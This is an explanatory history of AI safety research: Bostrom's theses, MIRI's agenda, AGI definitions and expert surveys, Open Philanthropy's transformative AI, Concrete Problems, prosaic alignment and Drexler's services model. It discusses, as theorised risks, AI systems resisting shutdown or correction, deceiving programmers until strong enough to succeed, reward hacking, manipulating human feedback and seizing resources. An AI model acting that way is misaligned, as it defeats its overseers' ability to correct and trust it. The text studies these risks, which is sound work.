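In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated these ideas more carefully. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of this skill could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligent machine could have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal.

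Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer the objection that a truly intelligent machine would realise such a goal is pointless. Parfit imagines a man who never cares about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. This may well be irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. The thesis therefore relies on a narrow definition of intelligence. Anyone who includes good judgement about goals in the definition can reject it, but a brilliant planner with a terrible goal would be just as dangerous if people declined to call it intelligent.

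Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones. He discusses five:

- staying in existence;
- keeping their present final goals;
- improving their own reasoning;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Even a machine with a modest goal might use more and more resources. A machine designed to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then, if it had no other goal, keep using additional resources to check that there are 32.

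Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition specifies a level of ability but not goals. Predictions that a system would resist shutdown and seize resources come from treating it as a planner with a goal, so they could apply to a machine well below that level.

### The 2014 research agenda

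These ideas became a research agenda on 23 December 2014, when MIRI published *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed problems they thought people could study before anyone knew how to build a superintelligent system. They asked how to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes.

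In a footnote to their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein call the 2007 universal intelligence measure "the type of formalization we are looking for", because it scores how well an agent would achieve some set of goals, but they add that it makes too many simplifying assumptions. Several of the agenda's research problems come from removing those assumptions.

Soares and Fallenstein justified this abstract approach by comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand the ideal know what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence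 before generally intelligent machines were built.

Soares and Fallenstein removed the assumption that the agent stands outside its environment. AIXI exchanges signals with the world as if through a keyboard and a screen, but a real machine is part of the world and can interfere with its own hardware. An agent that scored well on the 2007 measure would probably find ways to control its own observations, since its rewards arrive through them. Soares and Fallenstein thought that punishing such attempts would only encourage the agent to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed. They concluded that researchers should score an agent by what happens to the world. But a goal such as "make diamonds" then has to refer to something in the agent's model of the world, and the agent may come to describe matter quite differently from its programmers.

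The agenda's problem in decision theory is to say what would happen if an agent did something it is not going to do. AIXI compares the results of all its possible actions. But a program embedded in the world may be certain to take one particular action, so it is unclear what the others would have led to. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats its copy's choice as fixed and so betrays it, even though the two programs must choose alike.

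Logical uncertainty arises because real machines have limited time to think. Someone could know exactly how a complicated contraption works and still not know where a ball dropped into it will come out. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The problem gets harder when an agent designs a more intelligent successor. The agent cannot check everything the successor would do, since an agent that could do so would be just as intelligent as the successor. Proving in general terms that the successor's reasoning is sound is also difficult, because Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful consistent system of logic cannot prove its own consistency.

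Corrigibility, the willingness of a system to let people correct it, is the problem that follows most directly from treating an AI as a goal-maximiser. An agent will achieve less of its present goal if its programmers replace that goal, so it has a reason to resist or deceive them. A program with no lasting goal would not have this reason. Soares and Fallenstein reduce the problem to a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but should not try to cause or prevent the pressing. It will try to prevent this if it values shutdown less than carrying on, and to cause it if it values shutdown more. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had proposed adjusting the agent's preferences so that it is indifferent between the two, which they considered only a partial solution.

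Value learning, the problem of getting a system to learn what people want, depends much less on the idea of an ideal maximiser. Norbert Wiener had described a version of it in 1960 with a machine that learned from war games. Soares and Fallenstein imagine training a system on examples of happy people, labelled good, and suffering people, labelled bad. The system might learn to value any human-shaped object that looks happy, and so build simple animatronic figures. Greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent this, because a system could understand what its makers intended without pursuing it, just as people know that sex evolved for reproduction but still use contraceptives.

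Soares and Fallenstein's agenda is good evidence that a definition can shape research, since they name the definition they started from and several of their problems match its faults. Gubrud used the same term for machines that replace workers and soldiers, and he proposed treaties and inspections. This contrast is weaker evidence, because much of the difference may come from their fields. Gubrud was writing about international security, while Soares and Fallenstein were working on the mathematics of agents.

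Soares and Fallenstein also wanted problems that people could work on immediately, that few others were studying, and that humans could not safely leave to early AI systems. They considered methods for proving software correct crucial, but left them out because many people were already working on them. MIRI followed the agenda with papers on its individual topics and later retitled it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

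### Whether real systems will resemble the ideal

One objection is that real AI systems may be nothing like AIXI. A system might have learned a large collection of useful habits with no single goal behind them. It might pursue an aim in one situation and drop it in another. Proofs about perfect agents would then reveal little about it, and some of the problems in the 2014 agenda might never come up.

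Omohundro replied that capable systems will tend to become more like ideal agents. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip and never ending up better off. Rivals could exploit such inconsistencies, so competition tends to remove the ones they discover. A machine that can rewrite itself could look for all its inconsistencies before rivals find them. It would end up acting as if it were maximising a single measure of value.

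Omohundro partly acknowledged a gap in the argument when he said that the machine would remove its inconsistencies if doing so did not take too many resources. Bostrom gave this point more weight. An agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of removing them. The argument also assumes that the machine is free to redesign itself and already cares enough about its long-term results to want to. It makes it plausible that such a machine would become more consistent, but does not show how much more.

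Soares and Fallenstein could instead reply that an ideal is useful even if no real system reaches it, as with the tree of moves in chess. This is persuasive when programmers design a system to approximate the ideal, as they did with chess programs, but weaker when a system learns its behaviour from data and nobody knows what, if anything, that behaviour approximates. They also answered the worry that their work might prove irrelevant by saying that any work done in advance runs this risk and that waiting would be worse. That is a reason to start some work early, but not to prefer these topics.

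The objection weakens some parts of the agenda more than others. The puzzles about logic and about copies of oneself matter most if researchers need a precise account of perfect reasoning. The worry about shutdown applies to any system that has some aim, can foresee that being switched off would interfere with it, and can do something about that, however inconsistent the system is in other respects. Researchers could look for this behaviour in systems that learn from data, and from 2016 some studied safety problems in existing machine-learning systems.

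## Definitions by jobs and by historical impact, from 2005

Nils Nilsson's employment test of 2005 measures the share of human jobs that machines can do, a result that people can check, unlike that of Legg and Hutter's formula. Researchers soon began to use job-based definitions in surveys that asked experts when human-level AI would arrive. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, instead chose a definition based on AI's effect on history, and used it to explain why it was making AI risk a priority.

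### The employment test

Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the early leaders of AI research, wanted his test to replace Turing's. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of jobs, which includes receptionist, computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, paralegal, home health aide and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and he answered by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of them.

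A machine can pass Turing's test with five minutes of small talk, but to pass the employment test it has to do the work people are paid for. A home health aide, for example, has to help a patient out of bed, notice if something is wrong, and do the same again the next day. Turing expected a machine to get sums wrong on purpose to seem human, which would make it unemployable as a financial examiner. The employment test also gives a fraction instead of a pass or a fail, so people can use it to follow progress over decades.

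The test doesn't measure generality directly, because hundreds of separate programs, each able to do one job, could score as well as a single machine that had learned all those jobs. Nilsson did not want to reach the goal that way. He argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes this passage from his article.

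Adams and colleagues, a group of AGI researchers, adopted Nilsson's statement as their practical goal because they thought human intelligence was too varied for any detailed measure. But their plan for reaching it arranged milestones by the stages of a child's mental development, from infancy to adulthood, and had little to do with jobs. The definition gave them something to agree on but changed little about what they planned to do.

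The risk most obviously linked to this definition is unemployment, which was also Nilsson's main worry. In *The Future of Work* he mentioned that other people feared a threat to humanity's existence, then wrote that his own concern was the effect on employment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) had already asked whether machines that could reason and exercise judgement would put people out of work. That was 21 years before he proposed the employment test, so the definition cannot have caused his concern. He probably chose to count jobs because he had been thinking about them for decades.

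### Asking experts for a date

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, partly for Bostrom's book on superintelligence. They needed a description that experts of different schools would accept. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because people associated these terms with particular groups, and "human-level intelligence" because it provoked resistance. They instead used a new term, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), for a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person.

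In response to this wording, one expert wrote that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could refer to most existing professions or to the professions that most working people do. On the first reading, clock repair counts as much as lorry driving, even though far fewer people do it.

They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. The median estimate of the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing was 2040. However, 72 of the 170 had attended AGI conferences in Oxford that the authors had organised or hosted, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 came from the list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. The median among those 29 was 2050, compared with 2040 among the conference-goers.

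Müller and Bostrom used a definition close to Nilsson's, but instead of asking about unemployment, they asked how soon machines would go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions, and how likely the long-run result was to be an "existential catastrophe". The conference-goers gave such a catastrophe an average probability of 24 percent, and the most cited researchers gave it 8 percent. The interests of the people asking explain these different questions about risk better than the small differences in their definitions do.

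AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, used a stricter definition in a series of surveys that began in 2016, under which HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which had 352 respondents. The third, in autumn 2023, had 2,778. Grace, Stewart and colleagues, who describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), believe it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. They contacted people who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals, and 15 percent took part.

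Grace and colleagues produced their forecasts in three steps:

1. Each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance within 10 years.
2. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing how the probability rises over time.
3. They averaged everyone's curves and read off the year at which the average reached 50 percent.

This year is often called the median forecast, but it isn't the median of the participants' answers, as Müller and Bostrom's 2040 was.

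| Year asked | What machines must be able to do | 50 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2061 |
| 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | about 2138 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task that humans can do now | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
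| 2022 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2164 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The 2019 figure comes from a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Its wording allowed machines to fall slightly short of "every task", but its date was almost the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by around 70 years or more each time, though it looks like a smaller change.

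### Why "every task" and "every occupation" gave different dates

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations, which AI Impacts calls "full automation of labor". Both questions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

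An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. If a machine can do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, it can presumably do the surgeon's job. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier. Grace and colleagues found the 69-year gap surprising and say they do not know what caused it, but they suggest several possible reasons.

One possible explanation for the gap between the answers about tasks and occupations is that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain the whole gap only if participants thought such a disruption was very likely. Another possible explanation is that people think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. But when Grace and colleagues asked which existing occupation would be among the last that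 machines could take over, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. This is evidence against physical work being the main reason for the gap.

Participants may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace their workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the survey's wording rules out that requirement. This error in a review of forecasting methods gives some support to the idea, since busy participants could probably have misread the question in the same way.

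The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, participants estimated dates for lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job likely to be among the last automated. They therefore had a particularly difficult case in mind. "Every task" covers difficult cases too, but nobody had asked the other participants to picture one. This seems the most plausible of the explanations, especially since Müller and Bostrom also asked about professions and got an early date. Their question was about "most" professions, so people could leave out the hardest ones.

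Even with a single definition, the way the question was asked greatly affected the forecasts. Some participants were given a probability and asked for the year by which HLMI would reach it, while others were given a year and asked how likely HLMI was by then. The first group's combined forecast reached 50 percent in 17 years and the second group's in 34. Because the questions stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, the surveys are better evidence that expectations moved earlier over that period than that any particular date is right.

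Participants' concerns extended beyond work. Asked about the next thirty years, 71 percent thought worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 86 percent thought the same of false information. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave outcomes as bad as human extinction at least a 10 percent chance. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the researchers used a definition based on jobs but also asked about much larger dangers.

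A more recent survey tried to remove some of the vagueness. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel answered questions in April and May 2026. The superforecasters on it are people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The definition of AGI has these parts:

- The system is commercially available.
- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation.
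- It does so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This wording leaves out dishwashers and roofers' helpers, and it allows a machine to cost more than a person. It still relies partly on judgment, because the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert predicted 2050 and the median superforecaster predicted 2047.

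These dates may be too late. The same experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI system would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, and do so with 80 percent reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, wanted a definition that would help him decide how important AI was as a cause. For any cause, he asked whether it could change the world as much as the most significant developments in history. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) therefore defined "transformative AI" as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

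He knew that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. Under it, any one of three things is sufficient:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of such a transition.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its total wages.
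- A technology that itself consists largely of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main cause of such a transition.

The second condition is a version of the employment test with a specific figure. It is the only condition that people could check before the transition, since the other two depend on what causes the transition. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would probably meet the simpler one.

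Karnofsky made the term "transformative AI" broader than AGI, HLMI or superintelligence so that it would include systems that lack many human abilities. One such system might speed up research in an important science and be poor at everything else. Another might reduce the labour needed to interpret surveillance data, and so greatly increase a government's power. Karnofsky included these cases because their risks could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention, and because they meant that there were many possible routes to transformative AI, some of which did not require copying most of what the human brain does.

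The Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests that this distinction matters in practice. On average, its experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture. Their median answers about AGI imply only about a 20 percent chance of reaching it by 2039. This comparison is rough because it compares an average with medians, but many of the experts seem to think that AI could transform society before it can do every office job.

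The definition's breadth made it unclear. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser admitted that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, taking it for the "fourth industrial revolution" that business writers discuss, which usually means something much smaller. To show the size of change he had in mind, he plotted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history, and the industrial revolution stands out far above the Black Death and both world wars. If outsiders misread the term so often, it probably had more influence inside Open Philanthropy than on researchers elsewhere.

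Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He called this view "moderately robust" and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would support at least 1 percent. He found some support in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the most cited researchers gave a median date of 2024 for a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Transformative AI was mostly easier to achieve than HLMI, so its probability should be at least as high. But he thought the participants had answered off the cuff, and he gave more weight to long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Within weeks, the three advisers and their colleagues published a research agenda on AI accidents.

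Their discussions did not depend much on how broad the definition was. Karnofsky mainly argued that progress on a fairly small number of unsolved problems might let AI equal or surpass people in many intellectual fields, which is a route to something close to AGI. The narrower routes made his estimate safer, but he could have made much the same case without them.

### From the definition to the grants

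Open Philanthropy judged causes by how important they were, how neglected they were, and whether there was useful work to do. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky used the definition mainly to argue for importance. He thought transformative AI would matter far more than anything the organisation worked on in American policy, by enough to outweigh the good chance that it would not arrive within 20 years.

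The estimate also helped Karnofsky argue that there was useful work to do. He had previously given weight to the objection that AI would change so much before becoming dangerous that present research would be useless. That objection is weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, because the methods used to build it could then be more like existing ones. Conversations with researchers had also convinced him that some technical problems were worth studying however long transformative AI took to arrive.

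Karnofsky's emphasis on scale affected which risks he chose. He concentrated on misuse, for instance by terrorists or authoritarian rulers, and on accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He was less inclined to work on job losses, although replacing most workers was one of his three sufficient conditions. He expected unemployment to develop gradually, be less catastrophic and attract more attention from others. Nilsson and Karnofsky could therefore have worried about different effects of the same machine.

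In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, discussed another danger, which is that powerful actors could cause harm by how they respond to the prospect of transformative AI. If most future influence over the world will depend on AI, governments and companies have a strong reason to compete for it. This concern follows fairly naturally from a definition based on historical impact, because it depends on how much is at stake and not on how the machine works.

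In 2016 Karnofsky planned to fund existing safety organisations, technical research on accidents, policy analysis, and fellowships to train more people. Open Philanthropy went on to make grants of these kinds. It gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, $30 million over three years to OpenAI in 2017, and $55 million in 2019 to start a centre for technology policy at Georgetown University.

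But Open Philanthropy was interested in most of this before it had the definition. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier page with the same main title as Karnofsky's, describes the problem in terms of systems that can perform "many or even all" human cognitive tasks, and lists technical research, policy research and education as things a philanthropist could fund. In 2015 Open Philanthropy also helped fund a research grant programme run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks.

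Karnofsky wrote that without the 20-year estimate, AI risk would still have been important enough to be one of the organisation's focus areas, but he would not have given it such high priority. This was his own judgement about a decision he was explaining, so it deserves some caution, but it fits the earlier record. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, also explained that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to the views of individual leaders when it chose causes and grants.

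The definition of transformative AI therefore seems to have served more to justify spending additional money and senior staff time than to start the funding. The estimate may have mattered more than the definition, since Karnofsky might well have reached a similar figure for HLMI, given the survey results and his advisers' views, and set a similar priority.

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" programme "Navigating Transformative AI". Its *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that some people had thought the organisation opposed AI, or technology in general. The new name was meant to cover achieving AI's greatest benefits as well as avoiding disasters. Open Philanthropy said it was not leaving any area of grant-making or changing how it chose grants. Most of the money would still go towards preventing catastrophes, through technical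 safety research, governance work, and training for people entering the field.

Adding the term to the programme's title therefore had no immediate effect on its grants, though Open Philanthropy expected to broaden its funding over time. The definition had always allowed for broader funding, since a transition as large as the industrial revolution could be good or bad, but for nine years the organisation had used the definition mainly to argue for work on the dangers.

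## Safety research on existing machine learning, 2016–2019

In June 2016, six researchers published a list of safety problems that people could study without knowing what AGI would look like or when it would arrive. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were the technical advisers whose views had informed Karnofsky's estimate for transformative AI. The others were Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané.

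In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a real AI system. Either a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal or a fairly simple robot could cause such an accident. Amodei and colleagues complained that the focus on superintelligence in public discussion had led to imprecise speculation, and they wanted problems that researchers could test on existing machine-learning systems.

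### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The main example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that bring a higher numerical reward.

A cleaning robot might cause harmful side effects. If it gets a reward only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. Its designers could penalise breaking vases, but an office contains too many fragile things to list. They could instead penalise any change to the room, but then the robot would also try to stop people from changing anything. A better method is to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But suddenly doing nothing can also cause damage, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

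Another idea is to keep the robot out of positions where it could have a large influence. An existing measure of influence, called "empowerment", is based on how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. A robot with a single button that cuts off power to a million homes would score very low. A penalty based on this measure could also lead the robot to smash a vase to remove its option of smashing it later.

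Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing what the designers wanted. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes to clean. If designers notice that a clean office usually goes with heavy use of bleach and reward the robot for using bleach, it could pour the bleach down the drain. Similar things had already happened. An evolutionary program meant to design a timekeeping circuit produced a radio, which picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

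The problem of scalable oversight arises because careful supervision takes time. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone for its owner. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but not about every object it finds. Amodei and colleagues suggested testing whether a program could learn from occasional judgements. One proposed experiment would give the program its reward in only a random 10 percent of attempts and test whether it learned almost as quickly as it does when rewarded every time.

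Safe exploration is difficult because a robot that learns by experiment has to try things whose results it doesn't know. A cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can write a rule for each danger they foresee, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work less well for a system that runs a power grid, which could fail in far more ways.

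The last problem is distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. Cleaning methods that work in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. A robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. Such a system may also fail to detect that a situation is unlike its training data. Speech-recognition programs trained on clear recordings did badly on noisy ones, yet were often highly confident in their wrong answers.

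Amodei and colleagues described accidents that do not require general intelligence. They expected such accidents to become more important because reinforcement learning was growing more promising, agents and environments were becoming more complex, and systems were gaining autonomy. These trends are matters of degree, so the argument does not depend on deciding when a system becomes an AGI.

Some of the problems were already known. Reward hacking is a broader version of an agent seizing control of its own reward, which MIRI and others had studied in theory. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged this, but described MIRI's work as more philosophical and their own as empirical. They thought practical work would probably help against both short-term and long-term risks.

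That last claim is uncertain, since a method that works on a simple robot may fail on a more capable system. Amodei and colleagues, for example, suggested planting a weakness in a system's reward and stopping the system if it exploited the weakness, but admitted that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap. Taylor and colleagues (2016), who wrote a second agenda for MIRI, on machine learning, ruled out such solutions for the long term. They required methods that would still work on much more capable systems, and that therefore could not depend on a system failing to discover a fact or think of a strategy.

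The list also left out dangers that are not accidents in this sense. *Concrete Problems* mentions misuse, privacy and economic effects only as related topics. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey widened the scope of safety to include monitoring and systemic effects.

### Prosaic AGI

In November 2016 Christiano argued that work on existing methods might also be the best preparation for AGI. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that can replicate human behaviour but that people could build without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works, perhaps just by extending known methods and using much more computing power. The definition mostly describes how AGI would be built and gives no test for when it has arrived.

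Christiano's argument has several steps:

1. There is a reasonable chance, of more than 10 percent, that AGI will be prosaic.
2. If so, researchers already know roughly how it will work, and the details they have yet to learn would not make alignment much easier. They therefore have little reason to wait.
3. If AGI does require a new idea, it will probably still use many of the same techniques, so the work would remain useful.
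4. Alignment research matters most if AGI arrives soon, and in that case it is more likely to be prosaic.

Christiano imagined a company run by a powerful reinforcement-learning system that maximises profit. The system might make cheaper goods, but also manipulate people and influence governments. Researchers knew how to train a system to pursue a reward that is easy to calculate, but not how to train it to do what people want.

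Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible, and that people would first need to understand intelligence much better. Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument for this. If alignment was impossible, he thought it was important to find out early, because people would then have to agree not to build such systems. This is a good reason to study the question. Christiano also believed that prosaic AGI should be the largest focus of alignment research, but a 10 percent chance does not show that by itself, and he relied on the third and fourth steps to support it.

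If AGI may be prosaic, it makes sense to look for ways to train existing systems on human judgement and extend them to tasks that people find hard to judge. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* lists learning from preferences, amplification and debate among such proposals.

Learning from human preferences avoids the need to write down a reward. This is useful because a written reward can easily go wrong, as when a program in a boat-racing game went round in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning the race. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe a method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. It works roughly as follows:

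1. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the program's behaviour and says which is better.
2. A second program learns to predict these choices.
3. The first program trains to get high scores from the second.
4. The person compares new clips, and the process repeats.

Someone with no technical knowledge can use this method to teach behaviour that would be hard to specify in code, but it works only as well as the person can judge that behaviour. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue over which answer is better and point out flaws in each other's arguments, so that a person can judge a question that would otherwise be too difficult. Amplification breaks a hard question into smaller ones that an existing system can answer, then combines the answers. A new system can learn from the results and help with harder questions. Both methods are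 meant to solve the problem of scalable oversight, and would matter most for systems that know more than their supervisors.

Learning from human feedback became a standard part of training chatbots. Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), and OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released in 2022. Companies had a commercial reason to adopt the method because it made language models more useful, so their use of it doesn't show that they shared Christiano's concern about AGI. The method also didn't remove the danger of reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system that learns its reward from people may try to influence their feedback so that it ends up with a reward that is easier to get.

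### What remained when AGI dropped out

By 2018 several groups had published lists of safety problems. Everitt and colleagues, including Hutter, compared them in their review. They still used Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and thought it measured what matters for control, because when two agents have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. The table shows the main groups of problems and the agendas the reviewers linked to each.

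| Problem | Question | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | How can designers give a system the right goals? | MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Reliability | Will it keep those goals? | MIRI, DeepMind |
| Corrigibility | Will it let people correct it? | MIRI, DeepMind |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks? | Berkeley, DeepMind |
| Safe learning | Can it avoid disastrous mistakes in training? | DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley |
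| Intelligibility | Can people understand its decisions? | MIRI, DeepMind, Berkeley |
| Societal consequences | What will it do to law, politics, the economy and war? | Future of Life Institute |

"OpenAI" here means *Concrete Problems*, since Amodei had moved from Google to OpenAI. "Berkeley" means a 2017 agenda by Ion Stoica and colleagues at the University of California. Everitt and colleagues remark that the connection to AGI had "all but vanished" in that agenda.

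Any company using machine learning might have the Berkeley problems. Reliability and corrigibility mostly come up when researchers imagine an agent with lasting goals that it would protect, and in this comparison only the MIRI and DeepMind agendas include them. Researchers who stopped thinking about AGI could therefore keep much of the work but tended to lose these two topics. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison covers few agendas and relies on the reviewers' own sorting. Amodei and colleagues also mention the shutdown problem in passing, though it isn't one of their five problems.

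### General ability as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) rejected the idea that general intelligence had to belong to a single agent. He called his alternative "Comprehensive AI Services" and wrote that "comprehensive" was effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. A later proposal, "patchwork AGI", also spreads general ability across many systems.

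In a summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah, who later led the writing of Google DeepMind's safety plan, defines a service as an AI system that does a limited task with bounded time and resources. Drexler gives the example of a superhuman translator, which might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology. Its task ends when it has translated the text, so it has no reason to seize resources or prevent anyone from switching it off. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, and Drexler pointed out that this includes limited goals.

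A collection of services could be general because one of them would create new services. If no existing system could do a task, this service would build or assemble one that could. The same idea gave Drexler a different account of the intelligence explosion. AI research consists of human tasks, which AI can gradually automate, so AI can speed up its own development. The improvement would come from many research tools guided by people, without any machine having to rewrite itself.

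Drexler thought this made it easier to deal with what AI systems might choose to do, and drew more attention to what people might choose to do with them. He warned that services could help malicious people, threaten jobs, privacy and military security, and produce addictive products that please the people they harm. They could also help someone build a dangerous agent of the traditional kind. Services that were harmless individually might begin to act like an agent when combined, which he thought needed further study.

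The main objection is that a single agent might work better. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, observes that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so it may be wasteful to build them separately into hundreds of services. Many tasks are also hard to divide. To write his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. Shah adds that in image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole had outperformed those that people had designed in parts. He expected services to come first but a single agent to overtake them at most tasks.

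An agent might also emerge from the services themselves. Something has to coordinate them, and Ngo argued that a service able to coordinate any large task would need long-term plans and a broad understanding of the world. A company might gradually remove its human managers because they slowed the system down, then give the remaining system an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this scenario was dangerous and considered it more relevant than others.

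A service with a limited task could still produce a dangerous plan. In a discussion of Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked what would stop a planning service from proposing a cure for cancer that involved human extinction. Shah answered that the danger would be in the plan rather than the service's own goals, which should make the danger easier to find. This would help if someone read the plan before another machine carried it out.

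OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Later language models could each translate, summarise and write code, which supports his critics' view that general ability would come in one system. But companies also adapted these models to particular tasks and offered them as services, much as Drexler had expected.

### New definitions or better machines

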